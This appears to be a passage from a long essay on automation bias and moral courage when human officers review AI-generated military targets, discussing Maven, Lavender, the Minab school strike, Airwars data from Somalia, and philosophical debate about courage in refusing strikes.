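Visible evidence probably explains part of the difference, since a person can defend an answer based on a visible wing tip more easily than one based on a fading memory. Other causes may also contribute. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which hid one of the three features completely, people changed their answers only about three percentage points more often.

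The aircraft and drone studies also differed in what people knew about themselves and their adviser. The aircraft respondents had five practice rounds that showed them how good they were at the task, and they read a statement about the adviser's testing. The drone participants had one practice trial, in which the robot was programmed to agree with them. The robot also repeated its opinion just before the decision to fire. Any of these differences could have raised the rate, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

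The cadets' results suggest that training may also reduce yielding, but professionals still yield. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots shut it down, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter did so. The paper also cites a study in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

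The same paper distinguishes two kinds of error that a simple count would combine. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence that is readily available, like a pilot who carelessly follows a checklist without looking at the engine instruments. In strong automation bias, the operator has seen the contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway, like a pilot who reads the instruments but wrongly trusts the checklist over them. Jovchevski and colleagues regard strong automation bias as a surrender of the operator's own judgement.

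A pilot might read the instruments, believe them and still shut the engine down because he dreads having to explain a departure from procedure. He would fit neither description, because he trusts his own judgement but is afraid to act on it. The recorded results would not distinguish him from the other two.

### When refusing costs nothing

None of the participants in the drone or aircraft experiments had anything to fear from rejecting the machine's advice. The robot had no authority over them, no commander was waiting for the strike, and nobody would hold an inquiry if they didn't fire. We can learn a lot from their behaviour about what people believe when a machine contradicts them, but very little about what they would do if they disbelieved the machine and could lose their careers by overriding it.

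Fear could also make officers either more or less likely to yield. An officer afraid of letting an attacker through may accept a doubtful warning, while one afraid of being investigated for a wrong strike may reject a sound warning. If the second fear is stronger, officers would yield less than students do, and some of their refusals would come more from self-protection than from courage.

The effect of real stakes is just as hard to predict from these results. Holbrook and colleagues made participants take the task seriously, and judgement in the Wharton puzzles was better when there was a small payment, so people may be more careful when lives depend on them. However, Holbrook and colleagues admit that their simulation was not particularly stressful, and they suspect that stress makes people more willing to trust a machine that behaves like a teammate.

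In the drone and aircraft experiments, participants committed to an answer before they received any advice, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form an independent view to defend. Officers could therefore yield more often than these experiments suggest. The Wharton participants were free to consult the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle, but the researchers did not compare consulting it first with answering first.

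To measure how much fear adds to people's tendency to yield to machine advice, experimenters would have to penalize refusal, such as with a superior's displeasure or a mark on a record, and vary the penalty between groups. They would also have to ask participants privately, after they had fired, who they thought was on the ground.

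## Time, rank and tempo in targeting with AI

Officers who review targets recommended by a machine have careers to lose, unlike the volunteers in the experiments. They may also lack the time and evidence to form a doubt. Neither the American nor the Israeli military seems to have published the share of recommendations its reviewers reject, so outsiders can't say how rare refusals are, but the conditions of the work give several reasons to expect few.

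### Seconds per target

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 nominations in 5.6 hours, within a single shift. At ten minutes each, the review would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can read a label and glance at a picture, but cannot find out how old the picture is or who attached the label.

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). An article in War on the Rocks divides the first day by 1,000 to get about 86 seconds per decision. The same calculation for the month gives about 200 seconds. Both figures measure the pace of the campaign rather than the time anyone spent on a target, because several teams can work at once and planners can prepare fixed sites such as bases before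 a war begins. Twenty teams sharing the first day's work, for example, would have had almost half an hour for each strike.

Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, the company that runs the Maven Smart System. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If everyone worked twelve hours every day, each target got about five minutes of work for Iran and at least 100 hours for Iraq.

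Sankar sells the software and may be exaggerating. Losing some of the hours also did no harm to judgement. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. The important figure is how many of the 100 hours people had spent questioning the target, and neither Sankar nor Stanley gave it.

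The shortest reported reviews come from Gaza. In 2024 anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because of his name or a borrowed phone. About one name in ten was reportedly wrong, and the check would miss nearly all the errors involving men.

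The Israeli military disputes this account and insists that people, not Lavender, make the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of decisions made in seconds, and focus instead on the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, calls the reporting politically contested. Outsiders can't establish how long the reviews took without the review logs.

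The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A commander who has already accepted that one name in ten may be wrong has little reason to give reviewers ten minutes per name. The 20-second reviews, if the officers remembered the time correctly, could have resulted from accepting that error rate. A braver reviewer would still have had only a few facts to support an objection.

### The school at Minab

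On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

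Bloomberg gives the fullest account of how the school became a target, based on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous current and former American officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it. The main military intelligence database, which informs targeting, had classified the compound as an IRGC facility for years and still did. Some analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system that was not connected to that database.

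Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. Those dates are hard to reconcile, because images from 2019 should have shown what was visible a year earlier. Either the officials' images were older than reported, they were too poor to show the markings, or nobody studied them closely.

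Officials also told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on AI. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that these staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

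The claims about Minab rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The US military used Maven in the Iran campaign | Extensive reporting, and public statements by commanders about their AI systems |
| An outdated record listed the school as a military site | Anonymous officials, with satellite images that fit their account |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry |
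| Maven nominated the school or ranked it for attack | Nothing public establishes this |
| An AI system decided to attack the school | No evidence, and the Pentagon says people make such decisions |

The fourth claim is possible. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the campaign. But a human planner using the same database could also have picked the site, because the false classification predated the war. Livingstone reports that lawmakers asked whether AI had chosen the school and that former officials blamed people. She also cites a recognition rate of roughly 60 per cent for Maven. That is poor, but on the present evidence the failure at Minab came from an old record, not from software misreading an image.

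The Pentagon's findings could answer the question. In October, officials said its inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still going on. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to sources cited in The Straits Times. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

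If the officials' account is right, a reviewer's courage on 28 February would probably have made little difference, because the reviewer saw a site that the authoritative database listed as military. The people known to have noticed otherwise were analysts in 2019, who recorded it where the targeting staff would not see it.

### Goals for output

When a commander asks for a certain number of targets, it becomes harder for a reviewer to reject one. Someone must find a replacement for each rejected nomination, and colleagues notice the shortfall the same day. A wrong target that the reviewer approves counts towards the total like any other.

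Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East until 2025, described the system he built there by its volume of over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that, before Minab, the order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. They also blamed cuts in the teams that protect civilians. None of these accounts describes a quota for individual reviewers, but an officer can know what headquarters wants without one.

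Output goals also make refusals less effective. The reviewer in the earlier example approved 905 of 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong. If the commander insists on 1,000 approvals, the software must supply more names from further down its ranking. Suppose only 70 per cent of those are right. With the same skill as before, the reviewer will need to see about 117 of them to approve another 95, and about 17 of those 95 will be wrong. The total is then about 67 wrong strikes, compared with 100 if the whole original list had been approved, so the goal reduces the number of wrong strikes that refusals prevent from 50 to about 33.

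Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth advocates "maximum lethality" and scorns rules of engagement designed to limit civilian harm. A minister's slogan is weak evidence of what happens in a targeting cell, but junior officers can infer from it which kind of caution their superiors are likely to reward.

### Approval by many hands

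Several people usually review a target before a strike, which ought to make errors rarer. If five reviewers each independently catch half the wrong nominations, only about 3 in 100 of them get through. But each reviewer may check less carefully because four others will also look. If each then catches only a tenth, 59 in 100 get through, more than the 50 that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

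Independence between checks is just as easy to lose. Five people who read the same outdated record amount to one check, however carefully each reads it. According to the officials, staff in the Minab case expected Maven to expose bad intelligence, while Palantir held that finding it was the military's job. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, lists "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

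A reviewer who wants to check a target properly may not be able to reach the evidence. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. If opening the source data adds two minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes an extra 33 hours. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell from the sources why the system made its recommendation, because an AI system can combine them in a way nobody can retrace. The article in War on the Rocks contrasts this with a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed.

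Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into Minab would examine whether it had been reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A reviewer who can't see the sources can't judge that before a strike. The reviewer can only tell a superior that they are uneasy, and a superior in a hurry can fairly ask for more.

### Commanders who have vouched for the system

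Maven has powerful sponsors. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that every American combatant command uses the Maven Smart System. Stanley has called it revolutionary. Kurilla said his successor at Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the system Kurilla had built and "improving it every day".

An analyst in such a command can reject one nomination as a small professional judgement, but rejecting many calls the commander's own project into question. Rejections are riskier still because each one slows a process that the commander has publicly praised for its speed. Talbert argues that evaluation criteria, command climate and career risk shape behaviour as strongly as software design does. He writes from experience and offers no measurements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

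Analysts may also defer to a commander for reasons other than fear. The commander may have seen test results that the analyst hasn't, and an endorsement based on them is evidence about the software in general. But it is almost no evidence about one building, whose record may be ten years old, unless the commander has looked at that building too. An analyst who treats it as such makes the same kind of mistake Captain Carlson made in 1988 when he deferred to the Vincennes.

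### Who gets the blame

The threshold from the third section can also be calculated from the risks to an officer's career. Suppose he would be punished equally if superiors discovered that he had approved a wrong target or let an enemy go, and that they discover 1 in 20 wrong approvals and 1 in 5 escapes. An officer who considered only his career, and ignored the harm to the people under the missile, would approve any target with more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. If the two rates of discovery were reversed, he would require more than 80 per cent.

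Some evidence suggests that wrong approvals often go unpunished. On 1 April 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a lift in a pickup truck. The drone team had logged everyone who got in but had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an inquiry that acknowledged their deaths but found that the team had followed standard procedures, and nobody was ever held accountable. The article doesn't mention AI, so it bears on how the military treats an approved error regardless of how the target was identified.

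By contrast, the article in War on the Rocks argues that commanders have every incentive to want better checks, since a wrong strike puts their careers and possibly their liberty at risk. The response to Minab offers some support for this, though it has mostly concerned governments rather than individual commanders. Senators have demanded the report, and a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there.

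Fear of blame would make officers more cautious when victims are conspicuous than when they are obscure. An officer can foresee that the world will find out if a missile kills over a hundred children beside a known base. If it hits a pickup on a rural road, the dead may remain unidentified, as the Pentagon expected in 2018. Enemies who escape often go unnoticed too, because nobody can tell which rejected target was a real enemy until he attacks.

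A rule can sway a decision, as the American instruction of 2011 did in favour of forwarding doubtful missile warnings. No comparable rule for target nomination seems to be public, and none of the reporting on Maven or Lavender identifies an officer whom superiors punished for refusing. Fear of blame is therefore a plausible pressure in targeting, but it is much less well documented than time pressure.

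### Options that never reach the screen

All these pressures act on a person who is already looking at a nomination. Talbert describes a problem that arises earlier, which he calls the triage trap. Software searches far more material than people can and shows them what it ranks highest. A commander may see one highlighted building and be asked to approve it as a target. By then the competing explanations, the other targets and the option of not striking have dropped out, and the commander cannot overrule their exclusion without having seen them.

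He distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander sees only the recommended target. Telling a commander to be more sceptical may help with automation bias, but a commander in the triage trap has nothing else on the screen to judge the recommendation against.

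Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played for the enemy side. His team's AI was watching hotel cameras for a role-player from the other side, who slipped out of a side exit with his head down, in a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's feed lower and promoted others. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. The example shows how the trap works and how people can get out of it. The analyst had a second source and access to the video that the system had ranked lower.

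The argument needs two qualifications. First, a commander can always refuse a target on the screen, however few alternatives accompany it, so the trap removes reasons to withhold force but not the power to do so. It also prevents the opposite override, because a commander can't strike a real attacker whom the software has filtered out. Second, human staffs have always filtered what commanders see. An officer in the Iraq war depended on what the people in a targeting cell chose to pass on. Talbert accepts that the failure is old and argues that AI speeds it up.

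Minab fits the argument only in part. Nobody has shown that software hid anything there. The reviewers did not see the note that would have justified a refusal because two databases were not connected. Missing that note would have been just as dangerous if they had worked from a paper list.

Selection by software can also bring into view something people would have missed, as it did in a strike in Syria in October 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the strike, drawing on Manson's book about Project Maven. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had not noticed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said the three had been driving home from work, but the US military rejected his claim.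 The software correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat is telling the truth, it was a mistake to treat that vehicle as a threat. Without the detection, nobody would have had to make that judgement.

### The Airwars study of Somalia

Shabibi's article is also the most direct attempt so far to see whether Maven changed the number of civilians killed. He wrote it for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, which published it with The Intercept in November 2026. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

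| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about six percentage points, but with so few strikes in the first period, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

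Looser rules for strikes are a strong rival explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened them by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the 2018 strike that killed Luul and Mariam took place under rules of this kind. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can separate the two causes with these data.

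The study therefore does not show that Maven killed more civilians per strike, but it weakens the claim that AI targeting makes war more precise. A clear improvement should have appeared in the data, although looser rules could have hidden it. The increase in strikes matters for reviewers whatever caused it, because more than twice as many strikes in the same period means more than twice as many decisions. Even if the error rate per decision stays the same, there will be more than twice as many errors.

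### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon responds to most of these concerns by saying that people remain in charge. Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Cooper has also said that his staff kept final authority over what to attack and when.

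No public evidence contradicts this as a description of authority. As far as anyone knows, someone approved the strike on the school. But reviewers may have the authority to refuse without having the means, and the Pentagon has said little in its statements about how long they have, what they can see or how often they say no. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. In May, a senator suggested that AI-driven targeting was outpacing the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

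On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives heard testimony on the same gap. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. One of them, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not prove that a person controls the decision. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted human approval is enough. None of the five spoke for the military, but their point is sound, and one could test it by slipping known errors into a reviewer's list and counting how many the reviewer stops. A reviewer who stops none of them is being held responsible for strikes without having any control over them.

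A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

### Spending the saved time on review

Faster targeting software doesn't have to shorten human review. Maven can save roughly two thousand posts in a targeting cell. If the Army gave 21 of them to reviewers, those reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 nominations a day. On those numbers, a 20-second review would be a staffing choice rather than a technical necessity, although trained reviewers may be scarcer than posts.

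Software can also direct their attention. If checking recent satellite images took five minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites would take 83 hours. Checking only the 100 sites with the oldest records, picked out by the software, would take a little over eight hours, and a site like the school would probably be among them. The article in War on the Rocks proposes an AI that argues against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the commander is still deciding. It argues more broadly that militaries can't keep their present form of review at this tempo and should redesign it, with AI's help, before the systems are fully in place.

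So far commanders seem to have used the time for more strikes. Kurilla recalled that in Afghanistan the work of finding targets had limited the pace of operations. Once data analysis and then AI removed that limit, more strikes were possible and more people were needed to review them. A military under attack may have good reason to carry out the extra strikes. Feldstein complains that leaders have assumed more strikes will bring victory. In late November 2026, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still fighting.

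After Minab, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies reviewers may have missed, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg. Some Central Command staff had apparently thought Maven already did this. If the new tools work, they will give hurried reviewers specific grounds to object. They will also give reviewers more reason to assume the software has checked, even when a contradicting note is in a database it can't reach.

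## Judging whether a refusal was moral courage

Suppose a reviewer stops a strike because it relies on a ten-year-old record. The log entry will look the same whether she defied her commander or had his full support. Her refusal counts as moral courage only if she judged that stopping the strike was right, knew she might lose something by doing so, and stopped it anyway.

A refusal shows moral courage only if the person refusing could foresee some harm to herself. If superiors punish her months later for a reason nobody could have predicted, that is unfair, but it doesn't make her refusal braver. The harm can be small or unofficial. Peter Olsthoorn's *Ethics for Drone Operators* quotes a definition by Ian Miller in which moral courage overcomes "the fear of shame and humiliation". Miller lists what it enables people to do, starting with admitting their own mistakes and including defying immoral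 or imprudent orders.

Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness. Olsthoorn remarks that this view suited the Greek phalanx, a close formation that either too much or too little courage could destroy. Finding the right point between them takes practical wisdom, which *Virtues and Rules in War* (Rebera and Wood, 2025) describes as the ability to notice and weigh what matters morally in a situation and to deliberate well about it.

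The petty officer on the Vincennes who kept warning of a diving fighter shows why practical wisdom matters. He believed what he said and risked annoying every officer on the circuit, so he may have been morally courageous by the three conditions alone. But he could have corrected himself by comparing two altitude readings. Aristotle's standard places him closer to rashness, and it is the better standard for people who help decide whether to kill. Under it, they can still be brave when they are wrong, as long as they took as much care as time allowed.

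One brave refusal doesn't establish a brave character, so an inquiry into a single incident can seldom judge more than the act. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, quotes Aristotle's requirement that someone acting virtuously know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". Sparrow (2015), in *Drones, courage, and military culture*, likewise treats the virtue of courage as a settled way of feeling and responding, which takes more than one or two brave acts.

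### The argument over drone operators

Philosophical debate about courage at a screen has mostly concerned drones. In 2013, after a public row, the Pentagon dropped a planned medal for drone operators that would have outranked the Bronze Star. Jesse Kirkpatrick then defended the operators' courage in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Sparrow (2015) replied in the same journal with *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*.

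Kirkpatrick argues that critics focus too much on bodily injury. A drone operator may also risk reputation, money, career, psychological health and personal relationships, and facing any of these risks can take courage. Sparrow accepts much of this. He cites two studies that found mental health problems at comparable rates among drone operators and pilots of manned aircraft. He thinks the job arguably requires significant courage now that operators know of the risk.

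Sparrow is more doubtful that killing by drone takes moral courage. Kirkpatrick offered operators' later trauma as evidence that it does. Sparrow answers that an act can traumatise someone who had no qualms about it at the time, and that remembering this lack of qualms may be part of the trauma. In published accounts, some operators describe struggling with what they do, while others seem eager to fire. Sparrow concludes that at least some operators kill reluctantly and show moral courage in doing so.

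Refusing an order is a clearer case. An operator who won't fire on people she thinks are civilians may damage her career and her standing in a close-knit unit. Sparrow calls such a refusal the "epitome" of moral courage among drone operators, because disobeying is likely to hurt her more in the short term than obeying. He also gives reasons why refusing may be easier for them than for marines in the field. Militaries record the data going to and from a drone, so commanders are likely to be careful about what they order. Operators probably feel less terror and anger, and they face weaker demands of loyalty.

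He doubts that this courage is martial, the kind that belongs to warriors. In his view, drone operators fight wars without going to war, and military lawyers and accountants may also have to disobey immoral orders. He admits that nobody is likely to order a lawyer to kill, which makes the operator's refusal look more martial than the lawyer's. But this leads him to a paradox. If refusing to kill takes the most courage, then the bravest people are those who desert or refuse to serve at all, and "it stretches the imagination" to call their courage martial.

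Kirkpatrick insisted in reply that the operators' violence is combat and their courage is therefore martial. Rebera and Wood describe the result as deadlock. Olsthoorn finds the dispute somewhat semantic. Whether a refusal was brave does not depend on whether the courage is called "martial", though the word may affect who gets a medal.

Rebera and Wood also cite the psychologist and Second World War veteran Norman Dixon, who thought that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury. If he was right, armies have always depended partly on moral courage. The fear of disgrace that makes a soldier advance with his comrades may also stop a reviewer from speaking up in front of her colleagues.

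The paradox is much weaker if courage doesn't depend on which way a person decides. Sparrow mentions in a note that someone might need moral courage to disobey an order not to kill, for instance to save a comrade whom a commander would sacrifice for a trivial goal. Deserters may be very brave, but their bravery lies in the risk they take for what they think is right. An officer who disobeys orders and fires to protect others may risk as much.

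### Defying a machine and defying a commander

Sparrow and Kirkpatrick were writing about orders from people. A targeting system can't demote anyone or write them a bad report. Its output is usually a recommendation that the operator has formal authority to reject, so rejecting it isn't disobedience. Any courage involved is therefore in facing the superiors who have praised the system, the colleagues who have already agreed with it, and whoever will read the log.

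The machine can still make a mistaken refusal worse for the officer. Suppose the screen identified an attacker with 97 per cent confidence and the officer let him through. An inquiry would see that number, whereas there would be no such number if the officer had overruled a colleague's hunch. Approving the strike is safer for the officer, because if it goes wrong he can say he followed the system.

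Rebera and Wood also worry that soldiers will trust data from an algorithm too much and reports from their comrades, especially subordinates, too little. A junior analyst who disagrees with the software would then be at a disadvantage because of both her rank and the software's reputation.

An officer who refuses wrongly may have to live with the deaths of those he failed to protect, a burden that depends little on how others react. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander discusses moral injury, the damage to conscience that can follow from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes to be wrong. He argues that people who deploy autonomous weapons may feel responsible even for decisions the weapons made without them.

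That argument is theoretical, because the only evidence so far comes from the crews of remotely piloted aircraft. And if an officer who goes along with the machine may suffer as much as one who defies it, the risk to peace of mind can't by itself make defiance the braver choice, so whether it is braver depends on what else he stands to lose.

### Competence and luck

Some good refusals take only competence, because the officer's job is to read the evidence correctly. This was true of the officers of June 1980, who had little to fear. Competence isn't enough when an officer has reason to keep quiet. Vallor separates moral skill from virtue on these grounds, because someone can know what to do and still not do it reliably.

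Olsthoorn takes from the ethicist Stephen Coleman a distinction between moral dilemmas, in which the right course is unclear, and tests of integrity, in which it is clear but colleagues or self-interest push the person towards another. Competence can resolve a dilemma, but the officer may still need courage to pass a test of integrity.

The charge of luck is harder to answer. If the missiles reported in 1983 had been real, few people would now call Petrov brave. Olsthoorn discusses a case, first described by Peter Lee, in which a woman was supervising the crew of a Reaper drone on her first day as acting sergeant. Their target was a Taliban member on a motorbike, and everyone else present thought the object on the back seat was a parcel. She insisted it was a child, and she was right. Olsthoorn adds that she would have been equally courageous if it had been a parcel, though she might then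 have found it harder to speak up again.

She could control how carefully she looked and whether she spoke, but not what was on the motorbike. The same reasoning applies to Petrov. On the earlier estimate for a tense year, his warning had a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. If a thousand officers had received such a warning and rejected it for his reasons, about five would have dismissed a real attack, even though they were just as brave and careful as the other 995.

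People nevertheless judge the lucky and the unlucky differently. Philosophers call this moral luck. Alexander illustrates it with Bernard Williams's truck driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but something would seem wrong with him if he felt no regret. Like the driver, an officer whose careful refusal let an attacker through would have reason to regret what happened, but no reason to think himself a coward or a fool.

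### Inaction and obstinacy

A third objection is that refusing only means not pressing a button. This has some force for remote operators, who, as Olsthoorn notes, can protect civilians at no extra risk to themselves. Rebera and Wood report a similar argument by Marcus Schulzke, that delay can get a soldier on the battlefield killed but can't injure a distant drone operator. They point out, however, that delay may endanger allied troops or civilians. An operator with doubts can let the target drive out of view, say nothing and go home. The people on the ground survive, but he has shown no courage, and he may have been cowardly if he kept quiet to avoid an argument.

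Whether people openly take responsibility for a refusal is a better test of their courage than how the refusal turned out, because that is the part that requires courage. The acting sergeant contradicted everyone present. A reviewer who writes down why she rejected a target gives her commander something to hold against her and the next reviewer a reason to look again.

The objection fails completely aboard a ship that may be under attack, because holding fire could get the crew killed. Sparrow observes that moral courage may then require physical courage too, since someone paralysed by the thought of dying may be unable to do what he knows is right.

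The most serious objection is that praising refusals will lead people to refuse too often. In the earlier example of a machine that made 990 correct nominations in 1,000, more than nine in ten of the reviewer's refusals were mistakes. A force that honoured refusal for its own sake would get more mistaken refusals. Aristotle could reply that an obstinate person is rash and so not courageous. That is correct, but it helps only if someone can tell obstinacy from courage in practice.

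Rebera and Wood want soldiers who work with AI to balance humility with independence of mind, recognising where a system outperforms them and reserving their scepticism for what it does badly, such as decisions that need moral understanding. For example, a reviewer would be obstinate to reject an accurate count of vehicles because she dislikes software, but she would be using her judgement where the machine is weaker if she accepted the count and asked whether the vehicles were ambulances.

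Miller's list suggests that another sign of moral courage is willingness to withdraw a refusal when new evidence shows that the machine was right. Doing so in front of the colleagues who opposed the refusal risks humiliation, just as refusing did. A person who never withdraws a refusal is probably obstinate. None of these writers offers evidence on whether stories of brave refusal make people stubborn, so nobody knows how large that danger is. The possibility is still a good reason to praise the care behind a refusal, and to equally praise someone who checks just as carefully and then approves.

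### Petrov and the officer who keeps quiet

The cases described so far come out differently when judged by these standards.

| | Judgement | Cost the person could foresee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD officers, June 1980 | Sound | Very little | Competence |
| Petrov, 1983 | Reasonable, with much doubt | Blame if he was wrong | Moral courage, of a modest kind |
| Acting sergeant, Reaper crew | Correct, against everyone present | Her standing on her first day | Moral courage |
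| Petty officer, Vincennes | Careless | The annoyance of senior officers | Closer to rashness |
| Captain Carlson, USS Sides | Correct, then abandoned | Contradicting a senior captain | Loss of confidence, by his own account |

Petrov's judgement was reasonable given what he knew. How much he thought he was risking is less certain, because his later reprimand doesn't show what he feared that night. But he knew that he was contradicting a computer his superiors valued, and that if he was wrong, he would have misled them in the few minutes they had. He showed less courage than the popular story suggests, because judging warnings was his job.

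His apparent certainty is harder to admire. If he thought the odds were even but told his superiors flatly that the alarm was false, he withheld a doubt they might have wanted to weigh themselves. But a franker report could have frightened them into doing something worse. He may have been brave even if a franker report would have been wiser.

Silence is difficult to judge because it looks the same whatever the reason. Suppose a sailor sees on his console that an aircraft is climbing, hears others report that it is diving, and says nothing. He may assume that he has misread the screen, as people often do when a machine or a confident colleague contradicts them, in which case he lacks confidence or training. He may assume that the captain already knows. He may be waiting five seconds for a more urgent report to finish, which could be good judgement. But if he knows that nobody else has noticed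 and stays silent because he dreads looking foolish, he is being cowardly, even if most people would have done the same.

### Whether moral skill decays

Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argues that people acquire practical wisdom only through practice. They learn when to use force by making that decision repeatedly, seeing the results and taking correction from people who are already good at it. If machines take over the decisions, people lose that practice and moral deskilling follows.

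She thinks this could happen even with a human on the loop. Approving or vetoing a machine's decisions takes a much narrower set of skills than making them, and the supervisor may have a fraction of a second for each decision or hundreds of machines to watch. In her view, a person deserves the authority to override a decision only if they have become expert at making the same or similar decisions, and nobody in an automated force would make them regularly. She doubts that simulators can carry enough moral weight to replace that practice. She would prefer to confine automated warfare to tasks at which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate.

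Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, replies to a later version of this argument. He says the argument requires military virtue to be a separate kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. He finds that implausible, because the average soldier sees too little combat to form such habits. Such a virtue would also leave civilians unable to judge the armed forces they are supposed to oversee.

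Hovd's test case is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor had also used as a model. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. Thompson landed between advancing troops and fleeing villagers to stop the killing. His family had valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd suggests that this upbringing helped prepare him for what he did.

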